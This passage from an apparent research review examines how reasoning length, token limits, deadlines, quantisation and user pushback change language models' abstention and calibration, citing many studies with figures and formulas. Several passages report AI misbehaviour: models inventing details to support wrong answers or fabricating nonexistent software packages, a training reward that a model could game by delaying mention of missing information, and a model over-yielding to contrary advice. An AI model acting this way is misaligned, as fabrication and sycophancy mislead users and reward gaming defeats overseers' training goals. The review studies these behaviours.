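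Training a model to reason had a larger effect than changing its budget. Across the whole benchmark, s1.1-32B had an average recall of 0.43, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary model it was built from. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 0.46 and 0.66. Part of this gap may come from the test. After the reasoning, the researchers inserted a heading announcing a final answer, which could discourage a model from saying that there isn't one. They did this at every budget, so the heading can't easily explain why recall changed with reasoning length.

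A general shift towards answering, like the change in criterion described earlier, could explain that trend. A model that has barely started on a problem might tend to say it can't determine the answer, whether or not the problem is solvable. Checking this would require knowing how often models abstain on solvable problems at each budget.

### Unknown facts and missing information

The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that they used different kinds of question. A model can solve any AIME problem with enough calculation, but it can't calculate the length of a ladder if the question leaves out the necessary information. In both studies, extra reasoning tended to produce more answers. This helped on AIME, because more of them were right, but was harmful when the question had no answer.

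If the difference between unknown and unanswerable questions were the whole explanation, extra reasoning should also help with questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without a search engine. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions when given this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two.

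Most models became little or no more accurate when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, as reasoning grew to at least eight times its original length, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b.

Most of these new mistakes were on questions that the model had declined at lower effort (95.0% in gpt-oss-20b). Two models made fewer errors with more reasoning. Grok-3 mini's error rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, and a small DeepSeek model's fell by 12 points. Here too, the change was mainly in how readily the models answered. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it abstained on 93.1% and answered the rest correctly.

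So the distinction between unknown and unanswerable questions explains only part of the conflict. A better distinction is whether the model can use the question and what it has already learned to work out what it lacks. A little reasoning helps with some recall. On SimpleQA, two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points of accuracy as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then gained nothing more at 2,048.

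The studies also differ in who decides when to abstain.

| Study | What the model needs | Who decides | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues | A calculation | The researchers, with a threshold on answer probability | More answers, and more right answers |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Information missing from the question | The model, in its reply | The same amount of correct abstention or less in two open models, no clear trend in o1 |
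| Zhao and colleagues | A fact from memory | The model, in its reply | Few extra right answers; more wrong ones in several models and fewer in two |

None of the three compares letting a model decide for itself with applying an outside threshold to the same model, so we can't tell how much this second difference matters. An outside threshold might prevent many of the new errors on SimpleQA, if the model's answer probabilities stayed low for facts it didn't know. It would probably do less for the ladder problem, because Wagner found in the experiments described earlier that confidence read from a model's outputs is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer at all.

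### Reasoning on after the gap is clear

A person who notices that a problem lacks a crucial number has no reason to keep calculating. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models handle such problems. They recruited 126 people online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person judged whether six questions, a mix of school mathematics and common sense, were answerable, then typed either an answer or an explanation of what was wrong with the question.

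People spotted unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about as long on both kinds, with an estimated difference of 3% and an uncertainty range from about 13% in one direction to 21% in the other. They took about 39% longer on hard, answerable mathematics problems than on mathematics problems with missing information, as expected if they stopped when they noticed that information was missing. These times include typing, so they only roughly measure thinking time.

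The researchers also gave seven reasoning models 1,000 questions, warned them that information might be missing, and told them to stop reasoning as soon as they noticed that it was. All seven abstained less accurately than people did. Their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer, though the statistical support for a difference was modest (a probability of 85%). The difference was clearer in the four models the researchers went on to train, which averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones.

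Much of that reasoning came after the model had found the problem. Another model read the reasoning sentence by sentence and marked the first sentence that mentioned missing information. That sentence was usually in the first quarter of the reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used this marker to build a reward for training. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention the gap, the reward is

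r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the missing number in sentence 10. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. If it abstains after 40, it earns 0.63, and if it reasons for 40 sentences and then guesses, it earns 0.13. A model could also raise its reward by putting off any mention of the gap, but the trained models did not do this.

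Training with this reward shortened reasoning by 44% on average. The paper's abstract reports a 14.7% improvement in abstention, while its results section reports a 0.175 rise in recall. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.03.

The comparison groups suggest that shorter reasoning did not cause the better abstention. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, though it shortened reasoning on unanswerable questions by only 7%. A reward that penalized length cut reasoning on those questions by 81% and improved abstention too, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 0.09. Both of these methods and the marker method rewarded correct abstention and used training data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The marker mainly removed wasted reasoning, with little damage to useful reasoning.

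The trained models could still reason for longer on request. When a prompt called the task very important and asked for detail, the smaller models trained with the new reward added an average of 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, where reasoning could help least, and 134 on answerable ones.

### Forcing an answer at a hard limit

Budget forcing turns many unfinished responses into answers, some of them wrong. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) measured this trade-off by testing Qwen3-8B and the newer, smaller Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Without intervention, the models ran out of tokens on 88% to 99% of problems at the lower limit.

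The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was budget training, which made 50 updates to the model on 400 problems with the limit in force. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, since Chen and Li prove that penalties for wrong answers can teach a weak model to stop attempting problems. The second remedy was a cutoff applied after the trained model had answered. It withheld an answer if the least probable 10% of tokens in the written explanation and answer were, on average, too improbable. A statistical method called conformal risk control set the cutoff using separate labelled problems, aiming to keep wrong answers to 6.5% of all problems on average.

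The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from a test set called DAPO. The last two columns give the score per 100 problems when a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1) or three (L = 3), and a missing answer scores zero.

| Limit and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, no intervention | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
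| 4,000, budget forcing | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% | 18.0 | −3.2 |
| 4,000, forcing and budget training | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% | 22.5 | −15.3 |
| 4,000, forcing, training and cutoff | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| 8,000, no intervention | 35.4% | 0.8% | 63.8% | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| 8,000, budget forcing | 53.2% | 14.6% | 32.2% | 38.6 | 9.4 |
| 8,000, forcing and budget training | 57.5% | 26.4% | 16.1% | 31.1 | −21.7 |
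| 8,000, forcing, training and cutoff | 39.1% | 5.9% | 55.0% | 33.2 | 21.4 |

At 4,000 tokens, forcing added 21.0 right answers and 10.2 wrong ones per 100 problems. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit of a right one. Training increased both kinds of answer again. The cutoff then removed more wrong answers than right ones, and the full combination had the best score at either penalty.

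With 8,000 tokens, the combination no longer scores best. Plain budget forcing does when L = 1, and leaving the model alone does when L = 3, even though the model then leaves almost two-thirds of the problems unanswered. Left alone, Qwen3-8B rarely finished with a wrong answer, so running out of tokens acted as a crude filter against errors. Chen and Li likewise note that leaving the model alone remains competitive when errors are heavily penalized and the token limit is high. Their cutoff targeted a fixed share of wrong answers and was not tuned to either penalty, so a different one might score better.

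On a harder test set, Omni-MATH, the cutoff reduced the trained model's wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% at the lower limit and from 41.8% to 6.5% at the higher one. It also withheld many right answers, which fell from 29.3% to 16.7% and from 38.8% to 18.0%. The cutoff also needed labelled examples of the same kind of problem. For the smaller model, the cutoff set on DAPO let through every finished answer on Omni-MATH, leaving wrong answers on 9.8% and 12.8% of problems at the two limits.

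These experiments also test the claim that more reasoning improves discrimination. For the trained Qwen3-8B on Omni-MATH, the surprise score had an AUROC of 0.756 at the lower limit and 0.724 at the higher one. A score based only on the final answer's probability, which is close to the measure Jurayj and colleagues used, had an AUROC of 0.628 at the lower limit and 0.622 at the higher one. Doubling the limit improved neither AUROC. The comparison is rough, because the model finished more problems at the higher limit and the additional ones were probably harder. Still, a larger budget doesn't guarantee that confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

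Budget training does not always increase mistakes. Chen and Li also tested the mathematics-trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, without training it on code. With forcing at 4,000 tokens, it solved 49.2% of them, compared with 42.0% for the untrained model, and wrong submissions fell from 9.3% to 8.3%.

### Does reasoning make models overconfident?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that more reasoning improves a model's calibration up to some budget and then makes it worse. They wrote 47 questions designed to tempt a model into a mistake, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on these questions with four prompts, ranging from "answer directly" to an instruction to try several approaches and check the work, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 after each answer. They also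 tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only without reasoning, so all the evidence on budgets comes from the smaller model.

The table gives their results. Mean confidence comes from adding the reported accuracy to the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Requested reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
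| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

In the last column, calibration error rises from no reasoning to light reasoning, then falls to its lowest value with heavy reasoning. The proposed pattern was the opposite, a fall followed by a rise. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the mismatch and describe the result as partial support.

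The last two columns are also inconsistent with each other. Expected calibration error averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. With no reasoning, the overall gap is 0.493, but the reported calibration error is 0.044. Every row has the same problem. Either the two columns come from different data or one of them contains a mistake, so we can't draw any conclusion about budgets from the calibration errors.

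Reasoning seems to have helped, since overconfidence was about half as large with heavy reasoning as with none. This was mainly because accuracy improved while confidence was already close to its maximum. The increase from light to medium reasoning is the only sign of drift, and it might be due to chance in a sample this small.

The budgets were also only requests in a prompt, which are a poor way to control how long a model reasons. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses could be scored. The rest included refusals, hedges and confidence given in words, so the analysis discarded many of the responses most likely to express doubt. Hiremath and Hiremath warn that this could make the models look more overconfident than they are.

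The suggested explanation for the proposed drift is that models lock in a hypothesis. A model's first few tokens would commit it to an answer, and further reasoning would then raise its confidence without changing the answer. The proofs assume this commitment, so they show what would follow from lock-in without showing that it happens.

The data offer little support for lock-in. If lock-in were strict, accuracy would stay the same as reasoning gets longer, but it rose from 46% to 74%. Hiremath and Hiremath point to a logic question that the model got wrong in the same way with no reasoning and with light reasoning. But those were separate runs, so the repeated mistake may just be the model's usual answer.

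Zhao and colleagues found better evidence by reading the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on factual questions. In one example, the model abstained at low effort. At high effort, it moved from suggesting that somebody had "maybe" received an honour in 2005 to being "fairly sure", and it supported the wrong date with invented details. In SimpleQA runs that ended in a wrong answer, that answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answers probably appeared later in tokens, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as appearing earlier. The model also wrote more after first mentioning the wrong answer, and often repeated it.

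Lock-in therefore seems plausible when a model has to recall a fact and has nothing to check its guess against, but it can't be a general rule. When Jurayj and colleagues made their models answer every AIME problem at every budget, accuracy rose with longer reasoning, which is possible only if the models replaced wrong answers with right ones. A calculation can reveal a mistake, for example when two results disagree.

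Hiremath and Hiremath propose stopping reasoning once a model's stated confidence exceeds an independent estimate of its accuracy by more than 0.10, but they have not tested this rule. It could stop Llama 3.1 8B at the first check, because the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 49 points before any reasoning. The model would then return an overconfident answer, when further reasoning would have made it more accurate and halved the gap.

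### Newer, smaller and compressed models

Most of these experiments used small open models or commercial models from 2025. More recently, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on requests to fix software bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high.

The study reports no significant effect, with a p-value of 0.083. Its test compared the order of the four effort levels with the order of the four results. The orders matched perfectly, but 0.083 is the lowest two-sided p-value possible with four points, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 level. Each figure was uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the results are consistent with a small benefit or none. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the effort. GPT-5.4 mini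 is a small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

Operators short of computing power can also switch to a smaller model, which doesn't necessarily harm abstention on unanswerable questions. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had average abstention recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68. In Chen and Li's experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one after budget training. On DAPO with 4,000 tokens, the smaller model got 47.9% of problems right and 5.0% wrong, while the larger one got 41.4% right and 18.9% wrong. The smaller model belongs to a newer generation, so the comparison shows only that size is a poor guide to performance.

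Quantisation, another way to save computation, stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. It usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can affect confidence more. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which 4-bit quantisation lowered models' confidence in correct answers and increased calibration error, most of all on questions where the original model was already unsure.

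Lower confidence may be appropriate if the model has become less accurate. It is more dangerous for a model to lose knowledge and remain confident. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that compressed models often remained confident in wrong answers to questions affected by lost knowledge, even after the confidence scores were recalibrated. This happened even at settings where overall accuracy looked stable, so an operator who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

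A threshold chosen for the full model may be wrong for its compressed version. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three models on school science questions. Compressing them from 16-bit to 4-bit precision lowered their accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points, while the share of questions they answered changed more. One model, Gemma, became more uncertain, so more of its answers failed the threshold. The error rate stayed below its target at every level of precision because the researchers had set each threshold using the same compressed model that would answer the questions.

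## What happens when answers are due by a deadline

A token limit fixes how much a model can write. With a deadline, the amount depends on how fast the computer runs and how many other requests it is handling, and the model can't observe either. Time pressure can come from a system that discards late answers or from a statement in the prompt that time is short. Either can occur without the other, since a user may write "hurry" when nothing depends on speed, and a system may enforce a deadline that isn't in the prompt.

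### What a model can know about time

Language models have no built-in clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, point out that a model does no computation while it waits for a user's next message. It can't tell whether the user took ten seconds or an hour to reply unless the text includes a time. While writing, a model could estimate elapsed time from the length of its output if it knew its speed, which varies. At 50 tokens a second, for example, 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds.

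The researchers showed six open models pairs of conversations and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. Without hints, the models chose the longer text 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added token counts, along with timestamps showing that the shorter reply had taken longer. Two reasoning models followed the timestamps in at least 94% of cases, while the other four did so in 13% to 49%. Most of the models therefore judged time by length even when the prompt gave the actual times.

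### Telling a model to hurry

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the same models 2,017 questions, with and without a sentence saying that the user was in a hurry. The added sentence shortened replies by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On the two easier sets, each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

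On GPQA, three of the six models improved by about 3 to 4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency helped these models avoid needless exploration. That is doubtful, because the model with the largest gain, 4.2 points, shortened its replies by only 0.8%. Its gain amounts to about eight of the set's 198 questions.

Asking a model to speed up partway through a hard problem can do more damage. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open models as they reasoned and asked them to answer faster. Accuracy barely changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on competition mathematics and programming, mostly because some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic". It resembles a sudden drop in the bound, the amount of evidence needed to stop. If confidence also dropped,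 a model could still abstain sensibly, but the study measured only accuracy and length.

Forcing a model to stop reasoning doesn't guarantee a quick reply. When Wu and colleagues ended the reasoning section early on hard tasks, models often kept working through the problem in the answer, which was sometimes ten times its usual length.

Telling a model how long it has to answer can also change its judgements, even when the amount of computation stays the same. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked models whether people had broken rules, such as whether a well-trained guide dog violates a ban on dogs meant to prevent disturbance. In earlier research, people who had four seconds to answer gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to its wording. The researchers told models that they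 had four seconds to answer or had to reflect for 15, but accepted only a single token in reply, so the models did the same amount of computation under both instructions.

Switching between the four-second and 15-second instructions had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2 90B. When an act violated only a rule's wording, Gemini Pro 1.5 judged that it had broken the rule 54% of the time under the four-second instruction and 70% under the 15-second one. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 89% and 98%. In a follow-up, the time instructions affected all four of the newer, smaller models tested, but only two responded in the same way as people. These effects were also much less stable across prompt variations than the effects of a rule's wording and purpose. A model that abstains less after reading "you have four seconds" may therefore be responding to the words rather than to a loss of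 evidence.

### Countdowns and repeated reminders

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech. When the prompt stated the time limit only once, pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Showing the seconds remaining at every turn raised this to 32%. With a limit of five to nine turns instead, the agents reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so they were capable of negotiating quickly.

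The countdown led to more deals mainly by making agents more willing to accept offers. With the countdown, opening offers were worth about the same, but the odds of an agent accepting an offer of a given value were more than six times as high. Agents made even more deals when they were repeatedly told that the deadline was approaching and that they should act urgently than they did with the countdown.

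That message appeared from the first turn, when minutes remained, and didn't include how much time was left. Its success shows that the agents had been taking too long to settle, but not that they had learned to track time. Using a deadline well usually means becoming more willing to commit as time runs out, as in the earlier coin example, and a constant reminder gives the agents no information about when to do that.

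In later tests, the researchers told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Given a countdown | Told to estimate time left | Limit stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.3% | 55.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 23.7% | 35.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.3% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Estimating the time helped two models and slightly hurt the third. Longer reasoning can use up the available time. When the prompt stated the time limit once, Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31.3% of negotiations with reasoning turned off and in none with it turned on. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and had time for only a few turns.

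### Does urgency change abstention?

None of these studies measured confidence or abstention. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, agents could walk away from a negotiation, but that involves judging the value of an offer, not whether an answer is likely to be correct.

The closest evidence comes from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that were impossible to satisfy as written, such as requests to use software packages that don't exist. The models invented something in 54% of their responses and correctly declined in 31%. Some requests began "I'm on a deadline". One of these asked for help with a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite, and 16 of the 17 models complied.

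However, each request used only one of ten framings, so the overall rates don't show how mentioning a deadline affected the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, invented details for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, even when the request didn't mention a deadline. So the deadline may have had nothing to do with the dotenv-vault-lite result.

A direct test of urgency would ask the same questions with and without urgent wording, using several versions of that wording. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked models to rate pain from speech transcripts that contained no information about pain, under pressures such as an appeal to authority. It found that abstention rates based on a single pressure prompt were unreliable. A test of urgency should also record confidence, to show whether a model has become less sure or more willing to guess.

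### When late answers are worth more

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied deadlines enforced by a clock, using simulated laboratory decisions. A model receives noisy measurements of a sample and must accept or reject it. Apart from a tiny handling charge, accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. The researchers can calculate the exact probability p that a sample is good. Accepting is therefore worth

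p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and is the better choice when p is above 0.5. The payoffs are the same as for answering or abstaining when L = 1, with accepting in place of answering. If the model's decision arrives late, the system uses a fallback action, which is to reject the sample.

The main experiments compared Claude Haiku 5.5 in fast mode, which answers directly, and thinking mode, which lets the model choose how much to reason first. In a test that ignored arrival times, thinking cut the average loss relative to the best possible decision from 0.268 to 0.057 points. Most of fast mode's loss came from asking to continue work on samples it should have accepted, even though the schedule in the prompt showed that no time was left for further work.

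Another test used a new set of decisions that the model could only accept or reject. With a 60-second deadline, thinking mode earned 0.123 points more per decision than fast mode. With a 2.1-second deadline, the advantage was 0.005 points, and 54.5% of thinking mode's answers arrived in time. The model generated new answers for each deadline, so the test couldn't show whether the advantage shrank because better answers arrived too late or because the model gave different answers.

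The researchers therefore allowed 60 seconds, collected one answer from each mode for 1,200 further decisions, and recorded when each answer arrived. This let them calculate what would have happened under a shorter deadline. The table divides the thinking mode's answers by whether they would have met a 2.1-second deadline.

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 543 | 657 |
| Average gain over rejecting | 0.051 | 0.251 |
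| Answers that accepted the sample | 45 | 186 |
| Median thinking tokens | 0 | 225 |

The on-time answers made up 45% of the total but only 14% of the value. All the value came from accepting samples, because the system would otherwise have rejected them, and 186 of the 231 acceptances were late.

The late acceptances were also better decisions. Since accepting is worth 2p − 1, the averages in the table imply that samples accepted late had a 94% chance of being good, compared with 81% for those accepted on time.

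More thinking went with larger gains, but that doesn't prove the thinking caused them, since some decisions may both need more thought and offer more to gain. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared decisions of similar difficulty, late answers still gained more on average, though not in every small group.

### Why two averages give the wrong total

Barazandeh and colleagues show why an operator can misjudge the value of thinking by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average gain from an answer. Suppose half the answers arrive on time and the average gain is 0.2, which predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision. If on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, but the system gains only half of 0.05, or 0.025, per decision.

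In general, let T be 1 for an answer that arrives on time and 0 for a late one, and let v be its gain over the fallback. If every answer is valid, the prediction is too high by

E[T]E[v] − E[Tv] = −Cov(T, v),

where E denotes an average and Cov the covariance, which is negative when on-time answers tend to be worth less. If t is the share on time, the overall average gain is t × v(on time) + (1 − t) × v(late). Multiplying this by t and subtracting the gain actually delivered, t × v(on time), gives

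t(1 − t)[v(late) − v(on time)].

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. If some answers are invalid, this product is multiplied by the valid share. The error is zero if every answer is on time, if every answer is late, or if late and on-time answers have the same average value.

For the 1,200 thinking answers, the formula gives an error of 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. The two averages predict a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the system would have received only 0.023. Some of this error comes from mixing different kinds of decision. Within groups that shared the same task, number of measurements and collection period, the average error was 0.024 for thinking answers and close to zero for fast mode.

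A repeat with 300 new decisions showed a similar error, but it is still unclear which mode is better at 2.1 seconds. Fast mode was ahead by 0.025 in the first run. Thinking mode was ahead by 0.025 in the second, but that run's uncertainty range included zero.

### Withholding answers for lateness or low confidence

Unlike a confidence threshold, which withholds answers that seem likely to be wrong, a deadline withholds any answer that takes too long, even if it is probably right. In one simulated decision, the sample had a 99.98% chance of being good. Thinking mode correctly accepted it but took 3.65 seconds, which exceeded the 2.1-second limit, so the system rejected the good sample. Someone who saw only the rejection might have attributed it to caution rather than the time limit.

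Slow answers are sometimes worse, as they were in the competition mathematics runs described earlier. A deadline can then serve as a crude confidence filter by removing the answers most likely to be wrong, much as running out of tokens did for Qwen3-8B. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and no answer scores zero. A model answers 50 questions quickly and 50 slowly, and gets 90% of the quick ones right, for a score of 30. If it gets only 60% of the slow ones right, they score −30, so discarding them helps. If it gets 95% right, they score 40, so discarding them hurts. A calibrated model with a confidence threshold of 0.75 would make the right choice in both cases if it had time to finish.

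Barazandeh and colleagues' results show that the deadline often blocked answers from Haiku that were very likely to be right. The results can't show how well a confidence threshold would have chosen which answers to give, because the study did not measure Haiku's confidence.

Stating the shorter deadline made little difference to how quickly the model answered. On one set of 600 decisions, 54.5% of thinking answers arrived within 2.1 seconds when the prompt implied that limit, compared with 51.8% when it allowed 60 seconds. However, the model had to work out how long it had from a cutoff for the whole process.

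The effect of a late answer also depends on the fallback. The researchers rescored the original 1,200 decisions as if the system accepted a sample whenever an answer was late. At the 2.1-second deadline, thinking mode then scored 0.222 points per decision below fast mode, compared with 0.025 below under the original scoring. Accepting by default is like guessing on every question that takes too long, while rejecting by default at least resembles abstaining.

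### Delays outside the model

An answer can also be late for reasons unrelated to the question. In one test, the clock started when the measurement became available, before the system sent the request. Preparing and spacing out requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so at least 96.5% of answers in each mode missed the 2.1-second limit.

Requests from other users can also make answers miss a deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The server's total output rose from 140 to 438 tokens a second, but the average speed of each thinking answer fell from 35.8 to 17.4 tokens a second. The share of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

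If the first token appears at time t₀ and the model then writes r tokens a second, an answer of n tokens meets a deadline s roughly when

n ≤ r(s − t₀).

With average timings, 45 seconds left room for about 1,500 tokens when the server was quiet and 600 when it was busy. Thinking answers averaged about 1,400 tokens in both conditions. The busy server in effect imposed a much tighter token limit, but nothing signaled the model to shorten its reasoning. An operator who counted every fallback as an abstention would have seen the abstention rate rise from 21% to 99% with the same model and questions.

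One remedy is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer together, and use the fast one if the thinking answer is late. On recorded Haiku answers, this rule earned 0.0077 points more per decision than the better of the two modes alone, averaged over five deadlines, but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

### When a deadline discards less

The researchers did not detect the same effects in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its average loss compared with the best decision was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, but 1,200 decisions were too few to establish a difference that small. The advantage of thinking grew by 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines, but the uncertainty range, −0.013 to 0.045, includes zero.

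Sonnet's fast answers were already about as good as Haiku's thinking answers, so a deadline could hurt its performance less. Sonnet also met the deadline more often, finishing 87.2% of its thinking answers within 2.1 seconds. These results don't rule out a small effect. In a later analysis of the same Sonnet answers, late ones were still worth somewhat more than on-time ones (0.318 compared with 0.236).

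A deadline can hurt a stronger model's score more if that model slows down on hard questions. The researchers compared several Claude models on 480 decisions, split equally among easy, intermediate and hard. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the best action on 88% of the hard decisions, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. With no answers discarded, Opus scored 0.454 points more per decision than always rejecting would have. With a 2.1-second deadline, that gain fell to 0.047, while Sonnet in fast mode gained 0.284.

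## What happens when users push back or insist on an answer

Token limits and deadlines affect how much a model can work out before it answers. Pushback comes later, when a user objects to an answer in which the model already has some confidence. The model can then keep the answer, change it or withdraw it. The best choice depends on how strongly the objection suggests that the answer is wrong.

### How much an objection should count

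Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. An independent adviser who is right 60% of the time then picks the other option. The adviser would do this 40% of the time if the model were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its odds by 0.4/0.6. That gives 2.67 to 1, or a confidence of 73%. In general, if the model's confidence is p and the adviser's accuracy is a, disagreement gives

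new odds = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a.

If the adviser agrees, the last fraction turns upside down, and confidence rises from 80% to 86%.

A small drop in confidence can change whether the model should answer. The table uses an assumed penalty of three points for a wrong answer (L = 3), so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75.

| Accuracy of the adviser who disagrees | Confidence in the first answer | Confidence in the other answer | Best response |
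|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | Keep the answer |
| 60% | 73% | 27% | Abstain |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | Abstain |
| 90% | 31% | 69% | Abstain |
| 95% | 17% | 83% | Switch |

Abstaining is best when the adviser's accuracy is between about 57% and 92%. Many experiments on pushback don't let the model abstain, and record only whether it keeps or changes its answer.

A user's accuracy is rarely known, so a model should weigh an objection by how much more often the user objects to wrong answers than to right ones. If a user objects to 30% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by three, and the model's confidence should fall from 80% to 57%. If the user would insist just as firmly whether the answer was right or wrong, the objection provides no evidence and confidence should stay at 80%. Repeating an objection also adds no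 evidence if the user would have repeated it either way. A model that treated three objections from the 60% adviser as independent would wrongly lower its confidence to 54%.

An objection that includes an argument is different, because the model can check the argument. If a user points out an arithmetic error, the model can redo the calculation, and the user's general reliability hardly matters.

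### Advice from a source of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared models with this Bayesian ideal. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. In a second prompt, they gave it advice from another model and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They had invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

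Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With the answer visible, Gemma changed it only after contrary advice, which reversed 39.2% of the answers it contradicted. With the answer hidden, contrary advice reversed 85.0%. The averages imply that Gemma also changed about 12% of its hidden answers when the adviser gave no answer, so some of the changes were due to instability rather than advice.

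With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. The 2.58 figure is a rough average, because the ratio can't be calculated for an adviser at chance, whose advice should have no effect. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret, because with two options an ideal chooser switches only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the chooser's own confidence.

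| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal chooser switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 (so never) | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

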